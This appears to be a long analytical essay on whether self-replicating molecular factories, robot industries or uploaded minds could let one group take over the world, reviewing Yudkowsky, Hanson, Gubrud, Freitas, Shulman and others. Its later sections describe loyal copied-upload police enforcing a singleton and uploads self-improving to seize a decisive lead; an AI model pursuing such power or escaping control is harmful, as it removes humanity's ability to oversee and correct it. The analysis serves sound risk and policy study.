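Yudkowsky illustrates this by imagining technology sent back in time. A modern computer sent to 1950, with its software but no record of later science, would probably not have let even the Soviet Union take over the world, because nobody could have built the factories needed to make its chips. A future molecular factory might well be enough to take over the world if it came with a library of designs for power generators, surveillance devices and other equipment.

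In reality, the first owner would have to produce that library. Even with machines that could copy themselves, the owner would need to do a great deal of design and testing for each of the other requirements, which include weapons, a way to watch other countries and a way to govern them. Yudkowsky concluded that a week's lead might be far too short unless somebody had already published working designs. He thought Drexler's later technical book *Nanosystems* was cautious about everything except debugging, because it assumed that any failed part would fail visibly, immediately and without side effects. Programmers control every bit in a computer, yet it still takes millions of them to make computers do what people want.

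A reader of the essay asked whether Panama could have conquered the world if it had been the only country with atomic bombs in 1945. Another replied that Panama had too few people and too few ways to deliver the bombs, but that a weapon able to copy and deliver itself would need no occupying army. This is true if the goal is destruction, but securing the world requires leaving other people alive and making them obey, which is closer to what an occupying army does.

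### Partial replication

The essay's other reason for doubt is that self-replication comes in degrees. A factory might make 25, 50, 90 or 99 per cent of its own parts and still need an expensive computer chip from outside. If each factory makes a fraction f of its parts, a given supply of imported parts will support 1/(1 − f) times as many factories as it would if they imported everything. The supply goes twice as far at 50 per cent, ten times at 90 per cent and a hundred times at 99 per cent. These gains are large but gradual, and the owner depends on suppliers until the factory can make all its own parts.

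Several countries could therefore move through these stages close together. When one had machines that could copy themselves from whatever they found in the environment, others might have machines that needed a prepared feedstock, and still others might be making similar machines on assembly lines. All would still have their older weapons, and nuclear missiles would deter an attack with crude nanotechnology. Yudkowsky was willing to believe that no country would ever gain a sudden military advantage in this way. He also warned against trusting any such story very far, because any of its many details could be wrong.

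A gradual start would not make the later world safe, because a small technical lead would matter more than it does now. Today, a battery that is 50 per cent better changes nothing until somebody builds a factory to make it. If every army had general-purpose molecular factories, each could adopt a new design almost immediately, and a defence minister might have a few minutes to work out how a rival's improvement had changed the balance of power.

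Yudkowsky did not expect events to get that far. He thought somebody would use the enormously powerful computers that molecular factories could make to build an uncontrolled AI by brute force, and the world would end soon afterwards. If he is right, the owner of the machines would have to guard against its own staff and customers as well as its rivals, because these computers would be both its most useful product and the easiest way to cause the catastrophe.

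### How much a lead is worth

The value of a lead depends on how fast the machines multiply. Suppose two groups start with equal stocks of machines that double in time T, and one group starts a time L earlier. As long as both keep doubling, the leader has 2^(L/T) times as many machines as the follower.

| Doubling time | Leader's advantage after a one-week head start | Head start needed for a hundredfold advantage |
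|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 128 times as much | 6.6 days |
| 1 week | 2 times as much | 6.6 weeks |
| 1 month | 18 per cent more | 6.6 months |
| 1 year | 1.3 per cent more | 6.6 years |

A week's head start in building self-replicating machines could decide who rules the world if the machines double every day, but would make no practical difference if they double every year. At the slower rate, gaining a hundredfold advantage would take a longer head start than the United States had with the atomic bomb.

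The ratio can mislead because it leaves out how much each side has. Suppose the leader starts with one kilogram of machines that double every day, and a rival starts the same way a week later. At that point the leader has only 128 kilograms, which is hardly enough to conquer anyone. After forty days the leader has about 1.1 billion tonnes and the rival has 8.6 million, which is 128 times less but still a formidable stock. To keep its monopoly, the leader has to find and stop the rival while both stocks are still small.

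The advantage also shrinks once the leader runs out of materials or energy, because the follower reaches the same limit one week later unless the leader has already taken the follower's share. The formula assumes that both sides double at the same rate. If the leader's machines double even slightly faster, its advantage grows for as long as the race continues, but a follower with faster machines can overtake it.

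### Hanson's reply

Hanson accepted part of this. His 2003 message *Social Implications of Nanotech* lists several things that people might mean by nanotechnology, including a local plant that can copy itself within a year. He wrote that the first commercial or military power with full self-reproduction could gain a "large and sudden cost advantage". How large would depend on the previous cost of production, and how sudden on the time the plants took to reproduce. If a plant takes a year to copy itself, the bottom row of the table applies, and a small lead gives almost no advantage.

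Hanson (1999) doubted that anyone would build a factory that needed so little from outside. In *Dreams of Autarky*, he argued that people are rich because of a worldwide division of labour, which they are unlikely to give up for a long time. He classed self-sufficient nanotechnology with space colonies and other visions of a future in which part of the economy hardly depends on the rest. When a correspondent suggested that a sudden takeover would need at least a small country or a very large laboratory, and more likely a large country, Hanson answered "Fair enough". He found it hard to take seriously the fear that a small laboratory could take over.

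Hanson made the same case in the 2008 debate. A summary of his essay *Whither Manufacturing?* mentions one advantage of local factories, that customers would wait less time for their orders. But he saw "no general law of increasingly local production", as quoted in the Seasteading Institute's *Local production (not always)*. He thought people had generalised too much from the personal computer, which had moved computing from large centres into the home, and he noted that computing was by then becoming less local again. He agreed with Yudkowsky that automation would probably increase in small steps, but treated the share of inputs that a factory buys from elsewhere as a separate matter.

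Chris Phoenix, co-founder of a small think tank called the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, disagreed that manufacturing would just become a little more precise and automated each year. Phoenix (2003) pointed out that some technologies can be improved much faster than others. Computers advanced rapidly after the invention of the transistor, and no amount of work on vacuum tubes could have done the same.

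Hanson's argument is strongest as a prediction about ordinary business. A company that buys the parts others make more cheaply will usually outcompete one that insists on making everything. A government preparing to take over the world might accept the high costs of making everything itself in order to be independent. But to overtake an economy that benefits from specialisation, it would need a very short doubling time as well as complete self-sufficiency.

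### Arms races and pre-emptive war

If nobody gets a decisive lead, the same machines could make the world much more dangerous. Yudkowsky wrote in 1999, "Great power is only omnipotence when it's unopposed." He was worried by Thomas McCarthy's paper *Molecular Nanotechnology and the World System*, which he called one of the best reasoned and most depressing things he had ever read. Yudkowsky expected a slow and incomplete start to lead straight into the situation McCarthy described. In that case, he could hope at most that a few people would escape the planet before a catastrophe and finish building an AI in orbit.

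Geoff Holland of the Institute for Global Futures Research (2000) criticised McCarthy's paper as too dogmatic, saying that it repeatedly stated what nanotechnology *will* do and based much of its reasoning on the premise that nanotechnology would bring enormous new wealth. He wanted definitions, expert projections and an estimated timetable first, and he recalled that in 1950 people had expected to have robots in their homes by 1970. These are fair criticisms of McCarthy's confidence, but they do not address what rival states would do if the technology did arrive.

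In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, the physicist Mark Gubrud (1997) expected several countries to develop molecular manufacturing at roughly the same time, because research was already spread across universities and companies worldwide. He thought a serious race would begin only when success seemed perhaps five years away. A country could then buy a lead of a few years, but the cost would rise steeply the earlier it wanted to finish, and poorer countries would not be far behind because everything would soon become cheaper.

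The winner of such a race would have at most a few years to decide whether to impose a world order that prevented any competitor from emerging. Gubrud thought it probably would not impose one, because nuclear weapons would remain a powerful deterrent until nanotechnology was very refined, and politicians might not dare to attack a large nuclear arsenal even then. He also thought that leaders of a democracy would recoil from starting a war without immediate provocation, even against a power that had lost its nuclear weapons. Quester and the Office of Net Assessment study explain American restraint in the 1940s in much the same way.

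Gubrud thought that a large enough lead could overcome nuclear deterrence. Self-replicating factories could build shelters for a whole population within days of a decision to do so, along with huge numbers of interceptors, and small hidden devices might disable an enemy's weapons before it could use them. But a country that feared this could build more nuclear weapons, hide them better and find new ways to deliver them. Gubrud considered it implausible that any country would get far enough ahead to disarm all the others, but he thought the fear that one might would be enough to start an arms race.

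That race would lack arms-race stability, which exists when neither side gains much by building faster than the other. Gubrud estimated that advanced replicators might copy themselves in about fifteen minutes, so a country would fall behind by roughly a factor of two for each generation it missed, and by a factor of sixteen after an hour's delay. Each country would therefore be under strong pressure to start building as soon as it suspected that a rival had, and both might exhaust their materials within hours.

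Crisis stability means that neither side gains much by attacking first. As the number of machines grew, opposing machines would be mixed together throughout the oceans and in orbit, and closer to each other. A coordinated surprise attack could then destroy much of the other side's force before news of it spread. A country that knew its technology was slightly inferior might build in secret and strike early, while an established power might attack a newcomer that was catching up.

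Gubrud's figures assume advanced machines that work without special facilities. He expected early ones to be slower and to need controlled surroundings and special feedstocks, which would give diplomats more time. The instability he describes is a reason somebody might want a monopoly, but it also makes seeking one more dangerous, because a country that thinks a rival is about to gain a monopoly has a strong reason to attack first.

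Mike Treder, the other founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, added an economic cause of war. He argued in *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* (2005) that the threat of mutual nuclear destruction and countries' dependence on trade with one another had prevented a third world war. Local factories would weaken that dependence, because a country that could make everything it needed would have less reason to stay on good terms with others. Hanson's objection applies here too. If factories still depend on distant suppliers, trade will keep giving countries a reason for peace, and a takeover will also be harder.

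Treder expected nuclear deterrence to break down because governments would not know what weapons their rivals had. Nuclear programmes need large industrial plants that other countries can track, but molecular factories could produce a new weapon in vast numbers overnight, so any count of a rival's weapons could quickly become outdated. This uncertainty might make some governments more cautious, but it would tempt others to strike first. He also feared coups and civil wars, since groups within a country could arm themselves in the same way. According to *Nano-Guns, Nano-Germs, and Nano-Steel*, a war in which both sides had the technology could last a relatively long time and kill billions of people, but if only one side had it, the war might end very quickly and leave the victor "in total command of the world".

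### One international administration

Treder rejected a worldwide ban because somebody would break it and because the technology could relieve poverty and disease. He also rejected waiting to see what happened. His centre proposed to regulate the factories and put them under one international administration. Most of their products could not copy themselves or make anything else, so officials could judge each one on its merits. Because the factories could make weapons or more factories, they would carry built-in restrictions, much like Drexler's limited assemblers. The centre preferred one development programme to several because each extra one would give thieves another target and add another competitor to an arms race.

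This plan resembles the Acheson–Lilienthal report's international authority for atomic energy and would face a similar difficulty at the start. The countries closest to success would have to hand over their work while they were still ahead, and the others would have to trust an administration in which the leading countries had the most expertise. Gubrud called for a looser arrangement, an integrated security system built up by agreement. It would be "in effect a single global regime", but countries would keep their own laws and customs. He opposed a world government that could turn into a tyranny. In *Small Security*, a paper for the National Defense University in Washington, Petersen and Egan (2002) took up his argument and compared his system with the coalition that the United States was then assembling against terrorism.

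Any such regime, whether a conqueror or a treaty created it, would have to find secret factories. Robert Bradbury, another participant in the 1999 discussion, pointed out that rockets and uranium mining and enrichment are expensive and hard to hide, whereas biotechnology and nanotechnology can work at very small scales. Petersen and Egan quote a retired American admiral, David Jeremiah, who worried in 1995 that "five smart guys" from a poor country could use molecular manufacturing to turn the world upside down. Jeremiah also warned that badly informed restrictions could hold back law-abiding developers and give a permanent advantage to those who ignored them.

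Drexler had reached a similar conclusion, arguing that biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, each with medical or commercial benefits, so there is no obvious line between permitted and forbidden research. To verify a ban, experts from each side would have to inspect the other's laboratories constantly and in detail, which would require about as much cooperation as developing the technology together. The owner of self-replicating machines could in principle make enough sensors to watch every laboratory on Earth, and Yudkowsky's library of designs included surveillance equipment for that reason. But somebody would have to design those sensors and interpret what they recorded, and a short lead would leave no time for that work.

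Gubrud was more hopeful about detecting large stockpiles of weapons than about detecting research. He argued that if countries let their treaty partners monitor their territory, everyone could be confident that nobody was building up arms on a massive scale. He also thought a weak agreement would probably collapse in a serious crisis, as countries withdrew in response to threats. Based on his estimate of how fast advanced factories could work, a country that withdrew might complete its build-up in about a day.

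## Whether self-replicating machines can be built, and how fast they would multiply

Keeping order with self-replicating machines requires machines that multiply fast enough to stay ahead of every rival. Self-replication is possible, because living things do it. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes algae as micron-wide factories that run on sunlight and copy themselves. But algae make only more algae, and the owner of a pivotal technology would need something as self-sufficient as a living cell that could also make weapons, sensors and power stations to order.

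### Von Neumann's scheme

John von Neumann, who at times favoured attacking the Soviet Union, worked out in the late 1940s how a machine could copy itself. The idea seems to run into an infinite regress. A machine that builds things from instructions needs instructions for building itself, and if those have to contain a full copy of themselves, they never end. Von Neumann avoided the regress by having the machine use one set of instructions in two ways. His design has four parts:

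1. A constructor reads a description of a machine and builds that machine from parts lying around it.
2. A copier duplicates a description without interpreting it.
3. A controller switches the other two on in the right order.
4. A description covers the constructor, the copier and the controller, but not itself.

The constructor follows the description to build a new constructor, copier and controller. The copier duplicates the description, and the controller puts the duplicate into the new machine, which can then replicate itself. Cells similarly read their DNA to make proteins, and copy it separately when they divide.

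The constructor can build whatever somebody can describe, so the owner can add the design of a gun or a solar panel to the description, and every descendant will be able to make one. But von Neumann assumed a plentiful supply of finished parts. Real factories have to make or buy their motors and computer chips, and most of the practical difficulty is in doing so.

### Factories that make most of their own parts

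If factories make 99 per cent of the parts needed to build more factories, a fixed supply of imported parts can build a hundred times as many, but their number cannot keep doubling. Suppose outside suppliers provide enough parts each year for ten complete factories. The number of factories grows exponentially until the owner is building 1,000 a year. After that, the owner can add only 1,000 a year unless the suppliers expand.

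The percentage also depends on how it is measured. A factory might make 99 per cent of its own weight in steel, concrete and cable and still import its chips, which come from some of the most complicated plants in the world. Rivals could stop its growth by cutting off the chip supply.

The same arithmetic applies to labour. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) considers an economy in which machines can do all but one task in twenty. Production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because people freed from the nineteen automated tasks could do the remaining one. He expects engineers would probably have automated the last tasks by then.

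### The dispute over molecular manufacturing

In *Nanosystems* (1992), his technical case for molecular manufacturing, Drexler proposed machines that hold reactive molecules and bring them together at chosen points, a process called mechanosynthesis. A review by Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving that employs Binder, lists the book's main claims. Each device would perform more than a million operations a second, and a factory could assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours). Production systems could double their own capital equipment in the same time. The speed comes mainly from the parts' small size, since a part a million times smaller travels a millionth as far and can repeat its motion a million times as often.

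The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry for discovering fullerenes, which are cage-shaped carbon molecules. He argued that a machine could not place atoms one at a time because its "fingers" would be too fat to fit into the space where the reaction happens, and too sticky to let go of the atoms. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presents four letters between the two men.

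Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole molecules, as enzymes and ribosomes do, and each atom's bonds to its neighbours would hold it in place. Smalley replied that enzymes need water and that nothing that works in water can make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. If Drexler had in mind a chemistry that worked like enzymes but without water, Smalley wrote, chemists had failed to find it for centuries.

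Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes. He said that conveyors and positioning arms would bring the molecules together, and that keeping reactive molecules apart until they were needed would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley still thought that pushing two molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction, and that the reactions that worked reliably would make "a very, very short list".

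Smalley's argument about fingers therefore did not apply to Drexler's design. Smalley's objection about the number of usable reactions was much stronger, but only experiments could settle it, and neither man had experimental results.

Three years later a committee reviewing the US government's nanotechnology programme considered the question in the National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006). It identified no specific error in Drexler's calculations, but found his proposals hard to evaluate because many of the key ideas had not been demonstrated in experiments. To make large objects, a molecular factory would need a very low error rate, very high speed and almost perfect energy efficiency. The committee concluded that the levels engineers could eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It also noted that a calculation can show that a structure would be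 stable without showing how to build it. It compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 writings on space rockets. That comparison allows that his machines might eventually be built, since a rocket put the first satellite into orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky wrote.

Open Philanthropy interviewed five people for its 2015 review, including Drexler and Chris Phoenix, and found no scientific consensus. Most thought some form of the technology was possible in principle. Philip Moriarty, a physicist, expected it to work with only a limited range of materials. Another physicist, Richard Jones, doubted Drexler's preferred route, which starts by using soft biological molecules to build hard machines. Drexler and Phoenix thought a version powerful enough to be dangerous might take only a decade, given heavy investment and agreement on how to proceed. The other three expected it to take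 longer. That decade has passed, but the forecast depended on those conditions.

### Laboratory work in 2026

The experiments that Drexler and Smalley lacked have since begun. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) placed pairs of carbon atoms at chosen points on a silicon surface (*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*). The team, at the Ottawa company CBN Nano Technologies, includes Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who have studied self-replicating machines for decades.

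A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp tip over a flat surface. This team turned the arrangement round, so that upright molecules on one surface served as the tips and a flat silicon chip moved above them. Each molecule carried a pair of carbon atoms under a cap of iodine. To place one pair, the team went through these steps:

1. They used pulses of voltage to remove two hydrogen atoms from the chip, which left two reactive sites.
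2. They raised the voltage to knock the iodine cap off a molecule.
3. They lined the molecule up with the two sites, switched off the voltage and brought the surfaces together. After each attempt they took an image, and if nothing had changed they went 50 trillionths of a metre deeper.
4. Once the carbon had bonded to the silicon, they pulled the surfaces apart. The carbon pair broke away from the molecule and stayed on the chip.

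They then moved to a fresh molecule for the next pair. They did all of this at four degrees above absolute zero. Their largest pattern was an X made of nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms. They also attached second pairs to the first ones to make chains of four atoms.

The first pair landed in the intended place in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 per cent. The last step in building two chains side by side worked in 27 of 32. If the steps are independent, all four steps in that eight-atom structure would succeed at the first try about 70 per cent of the time. Freitas estimates that the simplest useful replicator would contain about 70 million atoms. If every atom took one operation and no mistake was acceptable, the replicator could fail no more than about once in 100 million operations to have an even chance of finishing a copy. This standard is too strict, because a real design could tolerate or correct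 some mistakes, but the failure rates in these results are still far above it.

These results partly support both sides of the old dispute. The reactions work without water or enzymes, which Smalley doubted, and they follow from mechanical positioning, as Drexler expected. But the list of reactions is still short. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), a paper from the same company a month later, extended it by reporting reactions that remove silicon atoms from a bare silicon surface as well as reactions that add carbon. All of these products are tiny, motionless structures on a chip. A replicator would need moving parts, a power supply and some kind of computer, and it would have to make them all itself.

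### How fast small replicators could spread

The best-known estimate of how fast molecular replicators could multiply is in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000). Freitas then worked at Zyvex, the company that Yudkowsky had hoped would conquer the world. He asked how quickly replicators that fed on living things could turn the whole biosphere into copies of themselves. He thought this was very unlikely to happen by accident, because such machines would be hard to design.

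His replicator has two arms that each place about a million molecules a second, so it could copy its 70 million atoms in about 100 seconds. The fastest bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes to copy themselves. With unlimited energy and food always within reach, the descendants of one replicator would consume the biosphere in about two hours. The wind would need about a month to carry them round the world from one point, but someone who released them at a million evenly spaced points could cut the journey to 40 minutes. Shortages could slow them down, since the existing designs used so much sulphur that collecting it might make each copy take up to 41 times as long.

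Heat is a tighter limit. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of these machines would release about 100 megajoules, roughly five times the energy in a kilogram of wood. If they worked too fast, they would boil or burn their own food. If they worked slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C, they would need about 20 months to finish. He thought this much warming was near the threshold that climate scientists would notice at once, and that faster replicators would be easier to detect. A colony on the sea floor would become detectable when it weighed about 20,000 tonnes and had used less than a billionth of the ocean's carbon. These estimates all depend on the 100-megajoule figure. Drexler's theoretical minimum is a thousand times lower and would allow the last doubling in about 1,000 seconds, but Freitas knew of no design that came close to it.

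These limits are reassuring about the end of all life but much less so about a seizure of power, which would not require consuming the biosphere. In one of Freitas's examples, heat begins to slow the replicators only when their total mass reaches about 50 million tonnes. If each replicator copied itself every 100 seconds, they would reach that mass in less than three hours, so anyone relying on global temperatures for a warning would get it too late.

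Local heat would give an earlier sign. If building each kilogram released 100 megajoules of heat, one tonne of machines that copied itself in 100 seconds would give off a gigawatt, about the output of a large power station. If copying took a day, the machines would give off 1.2 megawatts, and if it took a year, 3 kilowatts, about as much as an electric kettle. Fast growth is therefore hard to hide, though a small stock can go unnoticed while it grows slowly.

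No real population of replicators would keep doubling at its top speed. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) expect replicators to wear out, suffer damage or switch to other work once there are enough of them. The book also reports Freitas's conclusion that defences should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy.

### Robot factories that build robot factories

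Ordinary robots could replicate themselves without molecular machines if AI could do all the work that people do. They could run mines, steel mills and chip plants that produced more robots and more plants. *The Industrial Explosion*, a 2025 essay by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, examines this possibility. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, from a 2026 series by Binder, estimates a doubling time of about a year, in line with the earlier essay's estimate.

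Binder uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, and companion tables of how much equipment each industry owns. He looks for the fastest steady rate at which the economy can expand every kind of equipment equally while supplying all its own inputs and replacing what wears out. Von Neumann also worked out how to calculate this. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, because extra factories would have no workers. With robot workers, nearly all output could go into building more capacity.

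| Estimate | Doubling time | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, high costs | just over 2 years | robots and computing cost ten times the central estimate, and plants keep their present hours |
| Binder, half of output reinvested | 20 months | people consume the other half |
| Binder, main estimate | about 1 year | all output reinvested, 2017 production methods |
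| *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* | 4 to 8 months | owners choose new methods from existing or older technology |
| *Nanosystems* | under 3 hours | molecular factories work as designed |
| Freitas | about 100 seconds | the simplest possible molecular replicator |

The estimate of four to eight months depends on redesigning production for robots. Owners could do without offices and driver's cabs, and they could build cheap equipment that wears out quickly. They could also return to old methods. A 1947 steel mill used more workers but less machinery per tonne of steel, which would save money if robot labour cost almost nothing.

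Construction time limits how much such improvements help. Suppose each unit of capital produces k units of new capital a year, which take T years to come into use. The capital that starts work today was produced by the smaller stock that existed T years ago, so the growth rate g satisfies g = k·e^(−gT). If k is 0.8 and there is no delay, the stock doubles in about 10 months. A one-year delay lengthens that to 17 months, and doubling the machines' productivity would then shorten it only to 11 months. Binder expects robots working round the clock to build factories in three to six months, in which case delays would matter much less.

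Smaller machines could also multiply faster. An engineer who commented on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* argued that most industrial processes run five times faster if everything is five times smaller, and he estimated that a miniature economy would double in about five weeks. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* predicts that copying time shrinks in proportion to length for the same reason. The engineer acknowledged that ovens and electric motors do not follow this rule, so five weeks is probably too optimistic.

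All these rates apply to an economy that has already reorganised for growth. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery and metal for such growth. Binder calculates that, even if suitable AI arrived now, total production would take several years to double, and electricity generation would take about four. Energy is the tightest bottleneck with current technology, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*. Commenters on the first part of the series thought advanced chips might be a tighter one, because chip plants are complex and slow to build. Binder replied that chips make up a small share of the capital required, but he had not studied them in detail.

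Robot production is starting from a low base. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The supply of precision gears would cap output at roughly 500,000 a year until manufacturers expanded. If demand exploded at the end of 2027, they think 1.5 to 3 million a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. Their estimates mostly leave out robots helping to build more robots, which would speed up the later stages more than the first.

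None of this needs a superintelligence or even new science. The economists Trammell and Korinek also find that automating production alone would raise growth greatly. But this automation needs AI that can replace human workers in every kind of job, so a group planning to dominate the world with robot factories would first have to build general AI and make it safe enough to run them.

### Time for rivals to respond

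Robot factories would be a poor basis for a monopoly. As Binder notes, a two-year head start gives four times the production if production doubles every year. That would be a large advantage in a long conventional war, but it would not protect the leader from a rival's nuclear missiles. The advantage would be smaller during the first few years, before production has doubled once.

The leader could not build all this in secret. Denain and Rivière calculate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's factory in Texas. Other governments would see the plants, the new power stations and the orders for machine tools, and would have years to copy or bomb the plants. They might also build faster than the leader. A new factory takes six to nine months in China when speed is the priority, and two years or more in most Western countries. If the leader's economy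 doubled every twelve months and a rival's every eight, a rival that started two years late would catch up four years after it started.

The leader would therefore have to stop its rivals early, when it had little extra force to use against them. Binder doubts that it would be enough even for the two strongest countries, the United States and China, to agree to give up automated production. They would still have to keep robots and AI out of every other country, and any country that defected would be much richer within a few years.

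Molecular factories would be different if they worked as *Nanosystems* describes. Their capacity would double every 10,000 seconds, so a one-day lead would give the leader about 400 times its rivals' capacity for as long as materials and energy lasted, and the rivals might have no time to react. But they would have had plenty of time to prepare before the first factory was built. The people whom Open Philanthropy interviewed thought a sudden jump in dangerous capabilities was extremely unlikely to surprise anyone who followed the field closely, unless it came from a secret programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. They disagreed about how plausible such a programme was. It would have to get from patterns of 18 atoms to a working factory without a leak, whereas Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project, which had an easier task.

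## Proposals to enforce order with uploaded minds

A self-replicating factory would give its owner plenty of machines but nobody to design weapons, interpret sensor data or run the countries that surrendered. Uploads could do this work, because each emulated person would be a trained, experienced worker stored as a file.

### Making an upload

Making an upload would take three steps:

1. Technicians scan the brain. They preserve it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Alternatively, they swell the tissue in a gel until a light microscope can show the connections between cells. Both methods destroy the brain.
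2. Researchers translate the images into a model. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, people correct its mistakes, and equations describe how each cell responds to its inputs and how its connections change with experience.
3. A computer runs the model, which engineers connect to a real or virtual body so that it can see, hear and act.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. A simulation only has to produce the same behaviour as the original, while an emulation has to produce it through the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. It would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The difference matters to anyone relying on an upload,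 because the original person's loyalty and judgement have to carry over into untested situations.

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon describes three advantages that uploads would share with other digital minds. Their owner could copy one trained mind onto every available computer. Faster hardware would make the copies think faster. The copies would also work together more easily because they would all start with the same goals.

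Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* likewise expects that even one upload could become a vast population of very fast thinkers. But it also points out that a few large bombs could kill all the uploads if they lived in a few giant computing centres. A rival with nuclear weapons could therefore still resist, unless the uploads' owner had hidden or defended its computers.

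### Shulman's superorganisms

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that "superorganisms" would do better than other groups in a world full of uploads. These are groups of related uploads whose members are all ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

Shulman's argument starts from the fact that people work much better when rested and interested than they do on average. An employer could save an upload at its best moment, start a fresh copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on jobs that take less than an hour. The employer could also teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, build the next generation from those that learned best, and delete the rest. An upload that cared about its own survival would try to escape such treatment, but a member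 of a superorganism would accept it.

Some people might already be willing to be deleted and replaced by a saved copy. Someone who thinks that survival depends on psychological similarity could see replacement by a copy saved the night before as no worse than forgetting an evening of drinking. A soldier who would die once for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies could carry on with her life. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that people survive if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought that they die.

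Competition would make such uploads common. Employers would keep making copies as long as an upload earned more than its computer cost to rent, so wages would fall until they barely covered the rent. At that point, even a modest productivity advantage would let superorganisms outbid other uploads for computers.

A government could ban superorganisms, but Shulman thought that economies run by uploads might double in size every few weeks, so a country that allowed superorganisms could soon overpower one that did not. The country with superorganisms might also be more willing to fight. Ordinary people would be horrified by a first strike that destroyed the enemy completely but led to retaliation that killed nine in ten of their own population. Members of a superorganism would see these deaths as little different from routine deletion, because new copies could soon replace the dead.

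The same willingness would help anyone who needed loyal police and soldiers. The owner could put copies of a candidate through staged temptations, inspect the candidate's software directly and choose a saved version that passed every test. Billions of copies of that version could staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force. A fresh copy would replace each officer after a short period of work, before experience could change the officer's values. There could be one officer for every resident. Such a force could stop people from developing weapons of mass destruction and enforce limits on experiments with uploads. It could also uphold a liberal constitution or make a tyranny permanent.

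Shulman also describes how two governments that distrusted each other could police a treaty. Each would contribute copies of its trusted uploads to joint inspection teams. The teams would run inside an open-source program that protected them from tampering, and each member would have a separate way to raise the alarm. They could send only short public messages, which would leave little room for codes, and regular resets would erase any secrets they had seen. One objection to the Baruch Plan was that foreign inspectors would have learned where the Soviet Union's uranium was. Inspectors who forgot everything except violations would remove much of that objection, though both governments would still have to trust the computers that ran them.

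Shulman concluded that superorganisms would make it easier to form a singleton, which would increase the danger of a singleton with terrible values but reduce the danger from competition among uploads. Without a singleton, competition could force uploads to accept any change to their minds that raised output, even if it risked madness or altered their values. Eventually, little that people care about might remain. He thought the best course might be to select and test the earliest uploads very carefully, so that whatever developed from them would stay closer to human values.

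### Hanson's reply

Robin Hanson, who later wrote a book about a society of uploads, replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that sharing values is harder and less useful than Shulman assumed. Evolution and human institutions have often produced strong loyalty in teams and companies, but much less in nations. As the parts of a large system adapt to local conditions, their values may drift apart. Finding and correcting every divergence could take a lot of effort, because a mind may not keep its values separate from the rest of its thinking. Even people with identical values can coordinate badly. If sharing values more did prove useful, Hanson expected groups to become somewhat larger than today's, but he saw no reason why one should cover the world.

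He also thought that constant resets would hold back innovation. Copies that learn different jobs become different people, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A superorganism that kept resetting its workers to a single version would have workers who were fairly good at everything but worse at each job than a specialist. Evolution has already made people loyal to small teams, so making them more loyal would probably weaken some other trait, such as mental agility.

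Hanson believed that contracts could provide most of Shulman's gains cheaply. Before being copied, an upload could agree that the copy's life would end when the copy could no longer earn enough to support itself. Uploads would need enforceable property rights in any case, to prevent other groups from robbing or enslaving them.

In a discussion of the post, a commenter answered that the parts of a future system would communicate quickly and pool their knowledge, so they would not evolve independently. He added that a large organisation can tolerate a few rebels if they are weak. Shulman said he did not expect uploads to come first and had only explored what would follow if they did.

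Hanson's objections count against the idea that market competition would produce a global superorganism. They are weaker against a government that deliberately builds a loyal police force, since it could accept some loss of innovation. But because the officers would be identical, an argument that persuaded one of them to ignore a violation would probably persuade every other copy in the same state. A rival who stole the upload file could test arguments on it until one worked.

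### A one-day lead

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Total Nano Domination* also describes a race to build uploads. Molecular factories already exist in this scenario, so computers are extremely fast, and many states are trying to make uploads that can do research. One team succeeds a day before the others, whose uploads still have seizures and memory faults. The winning team's uploads have faults too, but they are sane enough to start repairing themselves.

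The uploads begin at 10,000 times human speed, so the first hour gives them a little over a year of thought. They use that time to reach 100,000 times human speed. The second hour gives them about eleven years, and by the end of it they run at a million times human speed and are working to make themselves more intelligent. Even if they got no faster, the remaining 22 hours would give them another 2,500 years before the next team succeeded.

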